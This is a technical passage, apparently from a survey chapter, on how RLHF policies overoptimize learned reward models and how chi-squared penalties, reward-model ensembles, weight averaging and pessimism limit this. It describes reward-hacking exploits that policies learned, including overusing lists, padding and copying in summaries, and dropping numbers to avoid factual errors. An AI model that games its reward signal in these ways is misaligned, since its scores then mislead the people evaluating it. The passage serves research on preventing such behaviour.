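Because of the logarithm in the KL divergence, making a response a million times as likely contributes only 13.8 nats, weighted by how often the policy writes it. The chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio itself:

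$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The heavy-tailed policy above, with its KL divergence of 0.013 nats, has a chi-squared divergence of about 500.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right quantity to penalize because it limits how far a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses, then its average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most

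$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

An error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses can grow to at most 0.5 at a chi-squared divergence of 12. Subtracting the divergence from the reward is therefore a form of pessimism.

The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

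where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier now grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.02, the 1% response with the 2-point lead takes all of the probability, while the one-in-a-million response with the same lead rises to only 0.01%. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, both took nearly everything. Chi-squared regularization separates uncommon responses from almost unheard-of ones much more sharply.

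Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this separation helps. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. The reward model scores the safe response correctly but gives 1 to a rare, worthless response that never appeared in its training data. If the reference model gives the rare response 0.5% of the time, the best policy gives the safe response at most about 83% of the time, whatever the KL coefficient β. A small β shifts probability to the rare response, and a large β leaves too much probability on the other poor responses. With a well-chosen chi-squared penalty, the policy gives the safe response 98% of the time.

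χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio. The two methods were compared on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter model and three seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
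| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the top row, the difference is within the noise. The new penalty mostly protects against a badly chosen β or too much training, so it improves final quality and ease of tuning much more than peak quality. Some of that protection comes from the penalty simply being stronger, since χPO kept the policy much closer to the reference model at the same β. The comparison also uses no separate reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a chi-squared penalty in reinforcement learning more broadly, and recommends that it replace the KL penalty in RLHF.

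### Penalizing only unfamiliar text

KL and chi-squared penalties both measure distance from the reference model. Exploitation depends on whether the reward model can score the text accurately, and text far from the reference model may still resemble the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize tokens that the training data does not support.

One method keeps the reward model's original language-modelling layer and trains it to predict the next token in the preference data, alongside the usual preference training. The network then produces both a score and an estimate of how likely each token is in that data. During reinforcement learning, the method assigns the lowest possible value to any token with essentially no chance of appearing there. It estimates the values of all other tokens as usual, so it doesn't penalise a policy that uses only those tokens, however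 far the policy moves from the reference model.

The test for familiar text identifies where the reward model fails. Dai and colleagues paired responses from RLHF training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the RLHF response contained only supported tokens, about the same as on its ordinary test set. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, when the RLHF response contained an unsupported token.

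They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. At all three sizes, their method reached a higher gold reward than plain PPO, a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. It also kept improving at KL divergences where the KL-penalized policies had begun to overoptimize. The extra layer barely changed preference accuracy and added negligible compute.

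The method gives the lowest value to good answers with unfamiliar wording as well as to nonsense. Prompts unlike those in the preference data create a similar problem, since there may be no familiar way to answer them. The method also cannot correct errors on familiar text. In the earlier example, lists appeared in the preference data, so a policy could still learn to overuse them. The gold reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model, whose judgments are more consistent than people's.

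### The same constraint on best-of-n

Best-of-n has no β. Its only setting is n, which controls both how widely the system searches and how much it exploits the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two by sampling from the chi-squared optimum without training the policy:

1. Draw n responses from the model and score them.
2. Find the value of λ for which $\max(0, (r_\theta - \lambda)/\beta)$ averages 1 over those responses.
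3. Go through the responses in order, accept each with a probability proportional to that weight, and return the first one accepted.

A high score makes a response more likely to win but no longer guarantees it. Sampling from the KL optimum in the same way can take on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, where $R$ is the range of the reward. The chi-squared version needs roughly $R/\beta$ draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $R/\beta$ is 10, the KL version can take about 22,000 draws, while the chi-squared version takes tens.

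In the worst case, plain best-of-n loses quality in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so more samples eventually make the output worse. Even with the ideal n, its shortfall shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The new method's shortfall shrinks as $\varepsilon$, the best rate possible, and extra samples never push quality below the level the method guarantees.

The new method's measured advantage depends on the reward model. When Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems with a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, plain best-of-n at n = 8,192 ended 5.6% below Phi-3-Mini's unaided accuracy, and the new method ended 0.9% above it. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, plain best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison used the best β for the new method but a fixed, very large n for plain best-of-n, which overstates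 the new method's advantage with the weak reward model.

*From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with the chi-squared paper, argues that this approach is too conservative. Because it keeps the whole distribution of outputs near the reference model, it restricts unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. The formula supports this criticism. If no response can become more than about ten times as likely, an excellent answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts can appear only about once in 1,000, however many samples the developer draws. The paper proposes applying pessimism to each response separately instead.

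### How recent recipes set the penalty

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Much of the case for dropping it comes from reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. A reliable checker leaves the model little to exploit, so the penalty is less necessary. *Scaling Up RL* notes that several recent recipes drop it for another reason, that a model learning to reason at length has to move away from its starting point.

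The gains from dropping the KL penalty can be small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it.

*APO* (2025), which trained models that handle both images and text, found a larger tradeoff. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics benchmark at most steps, but its score later began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting, so the penalty can be worth the slower learning even when the reward is accurate.

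*Scaling Up RL* keeps the KL penalty in long training runs because it stabilizes training and preserves variety in the policy's outputs. But as the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty came to dominate the objective and progress slowed. Resetting the reference model restored progress. Over many resets, the original β does not limit total drift, since each reset allows more.

In RLHF with a learned reward model, whether a KL penalty helps may depend on the quality of that model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) treats the penalty as a remedy for training that collapses early. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a set of stabilizing techniques that included the penalty extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and improved scores on Arena-Hard. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these techniques, and results were similar or slightly better.

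The two experiments used different policies and tested the techniques together, so they don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. They suggest that a strong reward model can make a tight KL constraint unnecessary, but this requires running a model ten times as large for every score. Developers without the compute for that can try a small β, such as 0.01 rather than 0.2, with an ensemble of smaller reward models.

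## Ensembles of reward models and the rule for combining their scores

The KL penalty discourages unfamiliar text whether it is good or bad. An ensemble of reward models can be more selective, because a good answer should score well with most members, while an exploit may score well with only some. How well this works depends on how much the members' errors differ and on the rule for combining their scores.

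### Building the ensemble

1. Train several reward models on the same preference data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They gave every member all of the data, because members trained on less of it perform worse.
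2. Put the members' scores on a common scale.
3. Combine the scores into one reward, and use it for best-of-n or reinforcement learning as usual.

The members of such a finetune ensemble all start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also built pretrain ensembles, whose members come from separate pretraining runs. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network several times. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes and released all 15 for others to reuse.

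Each member's scores can be off by a different constant for each prompt, since the Bradley-Terry loss ignores such constants. These constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift every response's mean score by the same amount. But they can make the minimum fail completely. If one of five members scores everything 10 points below the rest, the minimum is always that member's score, and the compute spent on the other four is wasted.

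Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the loss, $\eta\,(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$ with η = 0.01, which pulls the average of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead subtract each member's average score and divide by its spread, using data kept apart from the final test. Their method also stops a member with widely spread scores from dominating the mean, but it doesn't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

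### Five rules and an invented example

Suppose five reward models score three responses to a prompt. The first response is an exploit that four of the models overrate, and its scores are 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and −2. The second is an unusual but good answer that gets 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The third is an ordinary answer that gets 1.2 from all five models. In the table, μ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation.

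| Rule | Exploit | Unusual good answer | Ordinary answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Exploit |
| Median | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Exploit |
| Minimum | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Ordinary answer |
| Mean minus half the variance, μ − σ²/2 | −0.02 | 1.75 | 1.2 | Unusual good answer |
| Mean minus standard deviation, μ − σ | 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.2 | Unusual good answer |

The median is unaffected by the low score from the one member that detected the exploit. It would have worked well if only one member had overrated the exploit, however large the error, whereas a single very high score can raise the mean. With the minimum, one member's low score is enough to reject an answer. This stops the exploit but also rejects the good answer, because one member scored it slightly below the ordinary one.

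Taking the minimum score also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If members' scores for a response are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.54. A developer who adds members to improve accuracy therefore also makes the combined score more conservative, even if that isn't the goal.

Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean makes the rule more cautious as λ increases. In the example, the rule picks the good answer when λ is between about 0.1 and 1.6, the exploit when λ is smaller, and the ordinary answer when it is larger. These limits depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but only doubles the mean, so both limits fall by half. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

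If the fifth model had also given the exploit 3.5, all five rules would have returned 3.5 and picked it, because a better rule can help only when the models disagree.

### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward-model experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and learned from pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

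In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, up to n = 12,500, all three rules tested (mean, minimum and a variance penalty) ended about 30% above the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% above it when a quarter of them were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did on the noisy labels.

Those percentages overstate the benefit for most developers because they come from comparing gold scores at n = 12,500, where the single models trained on noisy labels were already past their peak. On the same noisy labels, responses picked by the ensembles beat those picked by single models only about 58% of the time. With the largest proxies, the win rate was 72% to 74%, so the advantage did not come just from using tiny reward models.

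With ensembles, PPO training needed a much smaller KL penalty to stop overoptimization. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance across the ensemble reduced overoptimization without any KL penalty, but did not stop it. Adding a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed β = 0.2, which reduced the policy's quality considerably. An ensemble can therefore raise output quality indirectly, by letting the developer use a smaller KL penalty, since that penalty also blocks improvement. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, the ensembles' results stayed near their best.

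The researchers also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained against the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained against the mean was moving towards text that at least some members scored wrongly.

Most reasonable values of λ worked, and going from three members to four helped noticeably, while a fifth added little. Picking the best single model in advance would have been harder than choosing these settings, and one benefit of an ensemble is that it avoids that choice. Best-of-n did not overoptimize the member with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses.

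### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing factually accurate news summaries, they used labels for whether one text follows from another. They measured quality with a T5 reward model larger than any in the ensembles. The table shows how often this larger model scored a summary chosen from 64 candidates above an ordinary response from the starting policy.

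| Rule | Finetune ensemble, 3 billion parameters each | Pretrain ensemble, 3 billion each | Pretrain ensemble, 220 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 73.1% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 71.5% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Single model, for comparison | 85.3% | 85.3% | 68.5% |

With the larger models, pretraining the reward models separately raised the win rate under the mean rule by 2.7 points, more than any change of rule did. The researchers found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other rules overall, although cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean for the smallest models. The mean also did best on the assistant task, where its win rate was 81.6% with the pretrain ensemble and 80.5% with the finetune ensemble, compared with 77.9% for a single model.

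For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, for a fixed number of steps that brought it roughly to convergence. These are the judge's average scores on the assistant task, with pretrain ensembles that use the mean:

| β | Single, 3 billion | Ensemble, 3 billion each | Single, 220 million | Ensemble, 220 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
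| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.20 | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.55 | −0.35 | 1.22 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the ensemble of large models made no difference, presumably because the policy stayed too close to the reference model to exploit their errors. Its advantage grew as the penalty loosened. For the small models, the best score was 1.43 with one reward model (at β = 0.1) and 1.75 with the ensemble (at β = 0.05). The ensemble raised peak quality and allowed a looser KL penalty, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. But it only delayed overoptimization, since its score had fallen to 1.22 by β = 0.025.

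Even these results may be too favourable. The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, to compare responses. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 comparisons showed more overoptimization than the T5 ones. For some policies, the win rates measured with PaLM 2 fell as KL divergence grew.

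The researchers then looked for exploits and found five that the ensembles did not prevent. The assistant's heavy use of lists, described earlier, is one. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case the ensemble members all gave the changed outputs higher scores, so even the most cautious rule for combining those scores would have penalized the change very little.

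### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They differ on whether any overoptimization remains, and much of that difference probably comes from the preference labels. Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model, with some flipped at random. Random flips don't favour any style, so the errors they cause can vary a good deal between ensemble members. People, however, have consistent habits that every member could learn. In the human data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more.

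This would also explain why different rules did best in different studies. Penalizing disagreement helps most when the members disagree about the answers they score wrongly. That was likely true of the 44-million-parameter models trained on noisy labels, where cautious rules beat the mean. With 3-billion-parameter models and human labels, the members probably shared more of the remaining errors, and a cautious rule mostly lost good answers.

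Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for longer. They ran reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues mostly ran it for 3,000 and plotted quality along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that KL divergence. Longer training gives the policy more chances to learn to exploit the reward model.

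Coste and colleagues' experiment could not detect errors that the gold model passed on to the proxies, such as a bias toward long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide for a developer working with human labels.

### Errors that every member shares

Theory supports ensembles of reward models if the models' errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average of independently trained reward models approaches the true reward as the ensemble grows, and that a policy trained on a reward close to the true reward keeps its gains when measured by the true reward. Reward models that share training data and pretraining are not independent in this sense.

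Afrin and Shihab work out what correlation does to the average. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

An ensemble of $J$ reward models whose errors have correlation $\rho$ is therefore equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 2. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four real reward models and found that together they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even unlimited similar models would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

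The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab had no access to true quality and measured errors against another learned judge. They show that random noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error that every ensemble member shares, which raises the apparent correlation between the members' errors.

When the errors have light tails, picking the best of $n$ candidates overstates quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ in expectation, ignoring constants that don't affect which candidate is picked. Here $v$ bounds the spread of the error in the ensemble's mean score. Compared with a single member, four independent members would halve this bound, while four members equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would lower it by only about 18%.

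Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. If all five members overrate a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and they had scored it correctly. Any statistic computed from the scores alone, including the variance, is therefore also the same. To detect the error, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers.

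Afrin and Shihab tested the rules on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. Every possible group drawn from five reward models (31 in all) chose among up to 32 answers from a very weak language model. All five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model. No rule was clearly better than the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. With so few successes, the test would have missed a modest difference between rules.

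Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems by asking four language models whether each solution was correct and averaging their confidence in "Yes". The four were the policy itself, built on Qwen, and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the average reward kept climbing, so the three frozen evaluators were not enough to stop the policy from exploiting the average. This isn't a clean test of an ordinary ensemble, because the evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and one of them changed along with the policy.

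### What a full ensemble costs, and one larger model instead

An ensemble of five reward models takes roughly five times as much compute as one model, both to train and to score each response. This matters less when the reward models are small relative to the policy. Coste and colleagues' five 44-million-parameter models together had less than a sixth as many parameters as the policy, so scoring took relatively little compute. Five reward models each as large as the policy would add a lot of compute to every step of policy training.

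Developers could use the same compute for one larger reward model. Coste and colleagues object that this requires a larger pretrained network, and they found that ensembles still helped as reward models grew. Many developers can now download a larger network, though, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison at similar scoring compute, since five models with 770 million parameters each have 3.85 billion in total, somewhat more than one model with 3 billion.

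| Test | Single, 3 billion | Finetune ensemble, 770 million each | Pretrain ensemble, 770 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

The finetune ensemble, the kind most developers can afford, did not beat the larger model on either task. Pretrain ensembles did about as well as the larger model or slightly better. In reinforcement learning, the best summary score from the T5 judge was 2.04 with the pretrain ensemble of smaller models and 1.73 with the single larger model. On the assistant task, the two were nearly level. An ensemble of small models is therefore not clearly worth choosing over one larger model for best-of-n. The reason to use one is stronger when the policy will train against it for a long time.

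### Shared backbones and low-rank adapters

Nearly all of a reward model's compute goes into the language model, not the small scoring layer on top. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one language model with three scoring layers, called heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. Each response passes through the language model only once, so scoring takes barely more compute than with a single reward model.

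A reward model with three heads and a set of three separate reward models reached similar gold rewards over three seeds, using 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Both avoided the decline that occurred with a single model. The three-headed model needed one pass through the preference data instead of three.

Sharing a backbone makes the ensemble less diverse. All the heads read the same internal state, so if the backbone has learned to treat lists as a sign of quality, every head receives that signal. For a fixed backbone, the Bradley-Terry loss has essentially one best set of weights for a head, so heads trained long enough on the same data should end up giving nearly the same scores. A short training run may help prevent this. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments suggest that three heads may be the best number, as more could add noise instead of useful variety.

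Low-rank adapters allow members to differ throughout the network. An adapter leaves the pretrained weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to some or all layers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version in which each member has its own adapter and scoring head, and the disagreement between members serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

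Adapters save memory and training compute but little scoring compute, because each one changes the network's internal states and the network has to process every response once per member. The members also share their pretraining. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) warns that ensemble members may be too alike and adds a training term that makes the adapters differ more. This term can separate the members' scores, but it can't supply the variety that comes from different pretraining runs.

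### Averaging the weights

A developer can also train several reward models and average their weights into one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains models that share the same pretrained network but start from different checkpoints of its initial fine-tuning, and it varies the learning rate, the dropout and the order of the data. Training takes as much compute as it does for a full ensemble, but afterwards there is only one model to store and run.

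Reward models fine-tuned from the same network can be combined by averaging their weights, although averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless model. The fine-tuned models' weights stay close together, and over short distances a model's score changes almost linearly with its weights, so the averaged model's score is approximately the average of the members' scores.

The small difference between averaging scores and averaging weights is useful. In a simplified model of training, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each run learns a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the weights makes it proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 4.5 times as much as one that 20% learn when scores are averaged, and about 20 times as much when weights are averaged. Weight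 averaging thus suppresses quirks of individual runs, including wrong labels that a run has memorized. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong ones than an ordinary ensemble and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

In the same formula, a misleading feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight, so weight averaging does not protect against the shared exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

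In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with the weight-averaged model beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so this measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Averaging the weights of two models also gave better results than an ordinary ensemble of two. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because larger ordinary ensembles were too computationally demanding to run. The best KL coefficient was again lower than for a single reward model. Increasing the number of members from six to ten delayed overoptimization but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the four added members were less accurate.

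Averaging the reward models' weights produces a single score, so the minimum and variance rules can't be used to penalize disagreement. The method also requires models that share their pretraining, which rules out pretrain ensembles, the most effective kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

### Merging experts

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several ensemble members in a single run. It copies certain layers of the network eight times to make experts. One expert processes every token, and a small router selects which of the other seven to add. After training on preference data, the method merges the experts into a single set of layers by weighted average. The weight of the always-active expert is fixed at 0.75, and the other weights are learned from 1,000 preference pairs.

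They measured the cost of each approach with reward models built on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters:

| Method | Training time | Time to score 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

Policies trained with the merged reward model generally reached higher gold rewards than policies trained with a four-member ensemble, under any of three rules for combining its scores, or with a model made by averaging the weights of three models. GPT-4.1 nano also compared the merged model's policy directly with the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score. With six routed experts active during training, the merged model's policy won 22% of comparisons, lost 18% and tied the rest. With four active, it won 12% and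 lost 17%.

Merging can also lower final quality. In the six-expert setting, the policy trained with the merged model reached a higher peak gold reward but then declined, while the gold reward with unmerged experts generally kept rising. A developer who can stop training near the peak would prefer the merged model. Otherwise, they might accept the unmerged experts, which take 2.4 times as long to score. Results were also sensitive to the weight of the always-active expert. The policy overoptimized at a weight of 0.1 and had the lowest final score of the four settings at 0.9.

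The baselines in these experiments were weak. On a helpfulness test, the single TinyLlama reward model chose the better response in only 44.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the merged model did so in 57.6%. The method's results may differ with reward models that already work well.

### Ensembles on larger models

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods at a more realistic size, using Llama3-8B and human preference data. The paper's own method, EPPO, penalizes a change in the policy's internal activity that tends to accompany exploits. GPT-4 judged EPPO against five-member ensembles under three rules and against six weight-averaged models. Because all of these methods were compared with EPPO, the results also rank them indirectly. The table shows EPPO's win rate minus its loss rate in percentage points, so a smaller number means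 the other method did better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| Weight averaging | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

Every ensemble improved on plain PPO in all four tests, but no combining rule was best in all of them. The minimum did best on helpfulness and general instructions, and the variance penalty did best on summaries. The mean was never the best, unlike in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results. Weight averaging beat the mean in every test while running only one model, so at this size the method that uses less compute lost little or no performance.

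The KL penalty needs little extra compute, yet it did better than the mean in three of the four tests and better than every ensemble on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately and trained the ensembles' policies with plain PPO, so the table doesn't include the combination that worked best for Coste and colleagues, an ensemble with a small KL penalty. The ranking is also indirect and can mislead, since a method that loses narrowly to EPPO might still lose to one that EPPO beats easily. A developer choosing between these methods should therefore tune the KL penalty on a single reward model first, and use an ensemble only if it beats that baseline.

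## Choosing how strongly to penalize uncertain rewards

Disagreement within an ensemble is one way to estimate how uncertain a reward is. Pessimistic methods use such an estimate to penalize the reward, and the developer chooses the weight of the penalty. If the weight is too small, exploits still score highly, but if it is too large, the policy avoids good answers merely because the reward model's training data contained few like them.

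### A lower bound and its two errors

Pessimism replaces the reward model's score with

$$L(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and λ is the weight. A score of 3 with an uncertainty of 0.5 becomes 2 when λ is 2. If λ is large enough that true quality almost never falls below $L$, then $L$ is a lower confidence bound, a value that the response very probably reaches.

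Suppose a system returns $\hat y$, the response with the highest $L$, although $y^*$ is the best one available. Writing $r^*$ for true quality, the loss is

$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y) = \big[r^*(y^*) - L(y^*)\big] + \big[L(y^*) - L(\hat y)\big] + \big[L(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat y$ has the highest $L$. The last bracket is the amount by which $L$ overestimates the returned response's true reward. It can be large when λ = 0, because picking the top score favours overestimated responses. If $L$ is a true lower bound, the last bracket is never positive either.

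The first bracket measures how far $L$ underrates the best response, and it grows by $u(y^*)$ each time λ rises by 1. Pessimism therefore corrects the overestimation of bad responses but underestimates good responses that are unfamiliar.

For instance, suppose the reward model correctly scores a familiar answer at 0.6 with no uncertainty, and scores an unfamiliar one at 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With λ = 1, the unfamiliar answer's score drops to 0.4, so the system returns the familiar one. Compared with applying no penalty, this gains 0.2 if the unfamiliar answer is really worth 0.4, but loses 0.4 if it is really worth 1.0.

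### When each error dominates

The same two errors appear in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call overestimation of the chosen policy "spurious correlation" and the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty". They prove that a valid uncertainty penalty eliminates the spurious correlation and that no algorithm can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty. The remaining error depends on how well the data cover the best policy's actions, not bad ones.

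A similar result holds in preference learning. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that pessimistic methods can learn a policy that performs comparably to any policy the data cover well. Without pessimism, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy the method could learn, which no preference dataset does.

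Overestimation is the main problem when the data include plenty of good responses but miss many bad ones that the policy can produce. It gets worse with more optimization. If reward errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest of 16 averages 1.8 standard deviations and the largest of 512 averages 3.0. So a penalty weight that is large enough for best-of-16 may be too small for best-of-512.

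Underestimation is the larger problem when the best responses are rare in the data. This is likely when the policy is stronger than the models or people who wrote the responses that labellers compared.

Pessimism is not always the best choice, even in theory. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) examines the simplest offline problem, choosing among a fixed set of options with noisy payoffs. It proves that the worst-case loss shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-sampled option. Rules that lower uncertain scores and rules that raise them can both reach that rate when suitably adjusted, so worst-case loss alone is no reason to prefer pessimism.

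*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that always taking the action with the highest expected reward, given the data, does at least as well on average as any other policy, including a pessimistic one that penalizes uncertainty. In the example above, if 0.7 is the correct expected reward for the unfamiliar answer, the system should return that answer.

This proof requires correct expectations, but a reward model's raw score on unfamiliar text is rarely a correct expectation. Training fits the existing labels and does little to pull the scores of unfamiliar responses towards a sensible average. Some pessimism therefore corrects for bad estimates, which also helps average quality. Any further pessimism serves to protect against rare disasters, so a developer who cares about average quality should use less of it than one who needs to avoid such disasters.

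### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a pessimistic reward from a game against an adversary. The reward model supplies a distribution $p$ of possible rewards for each response, such as the scores from an ensemble. The adversary replaces $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

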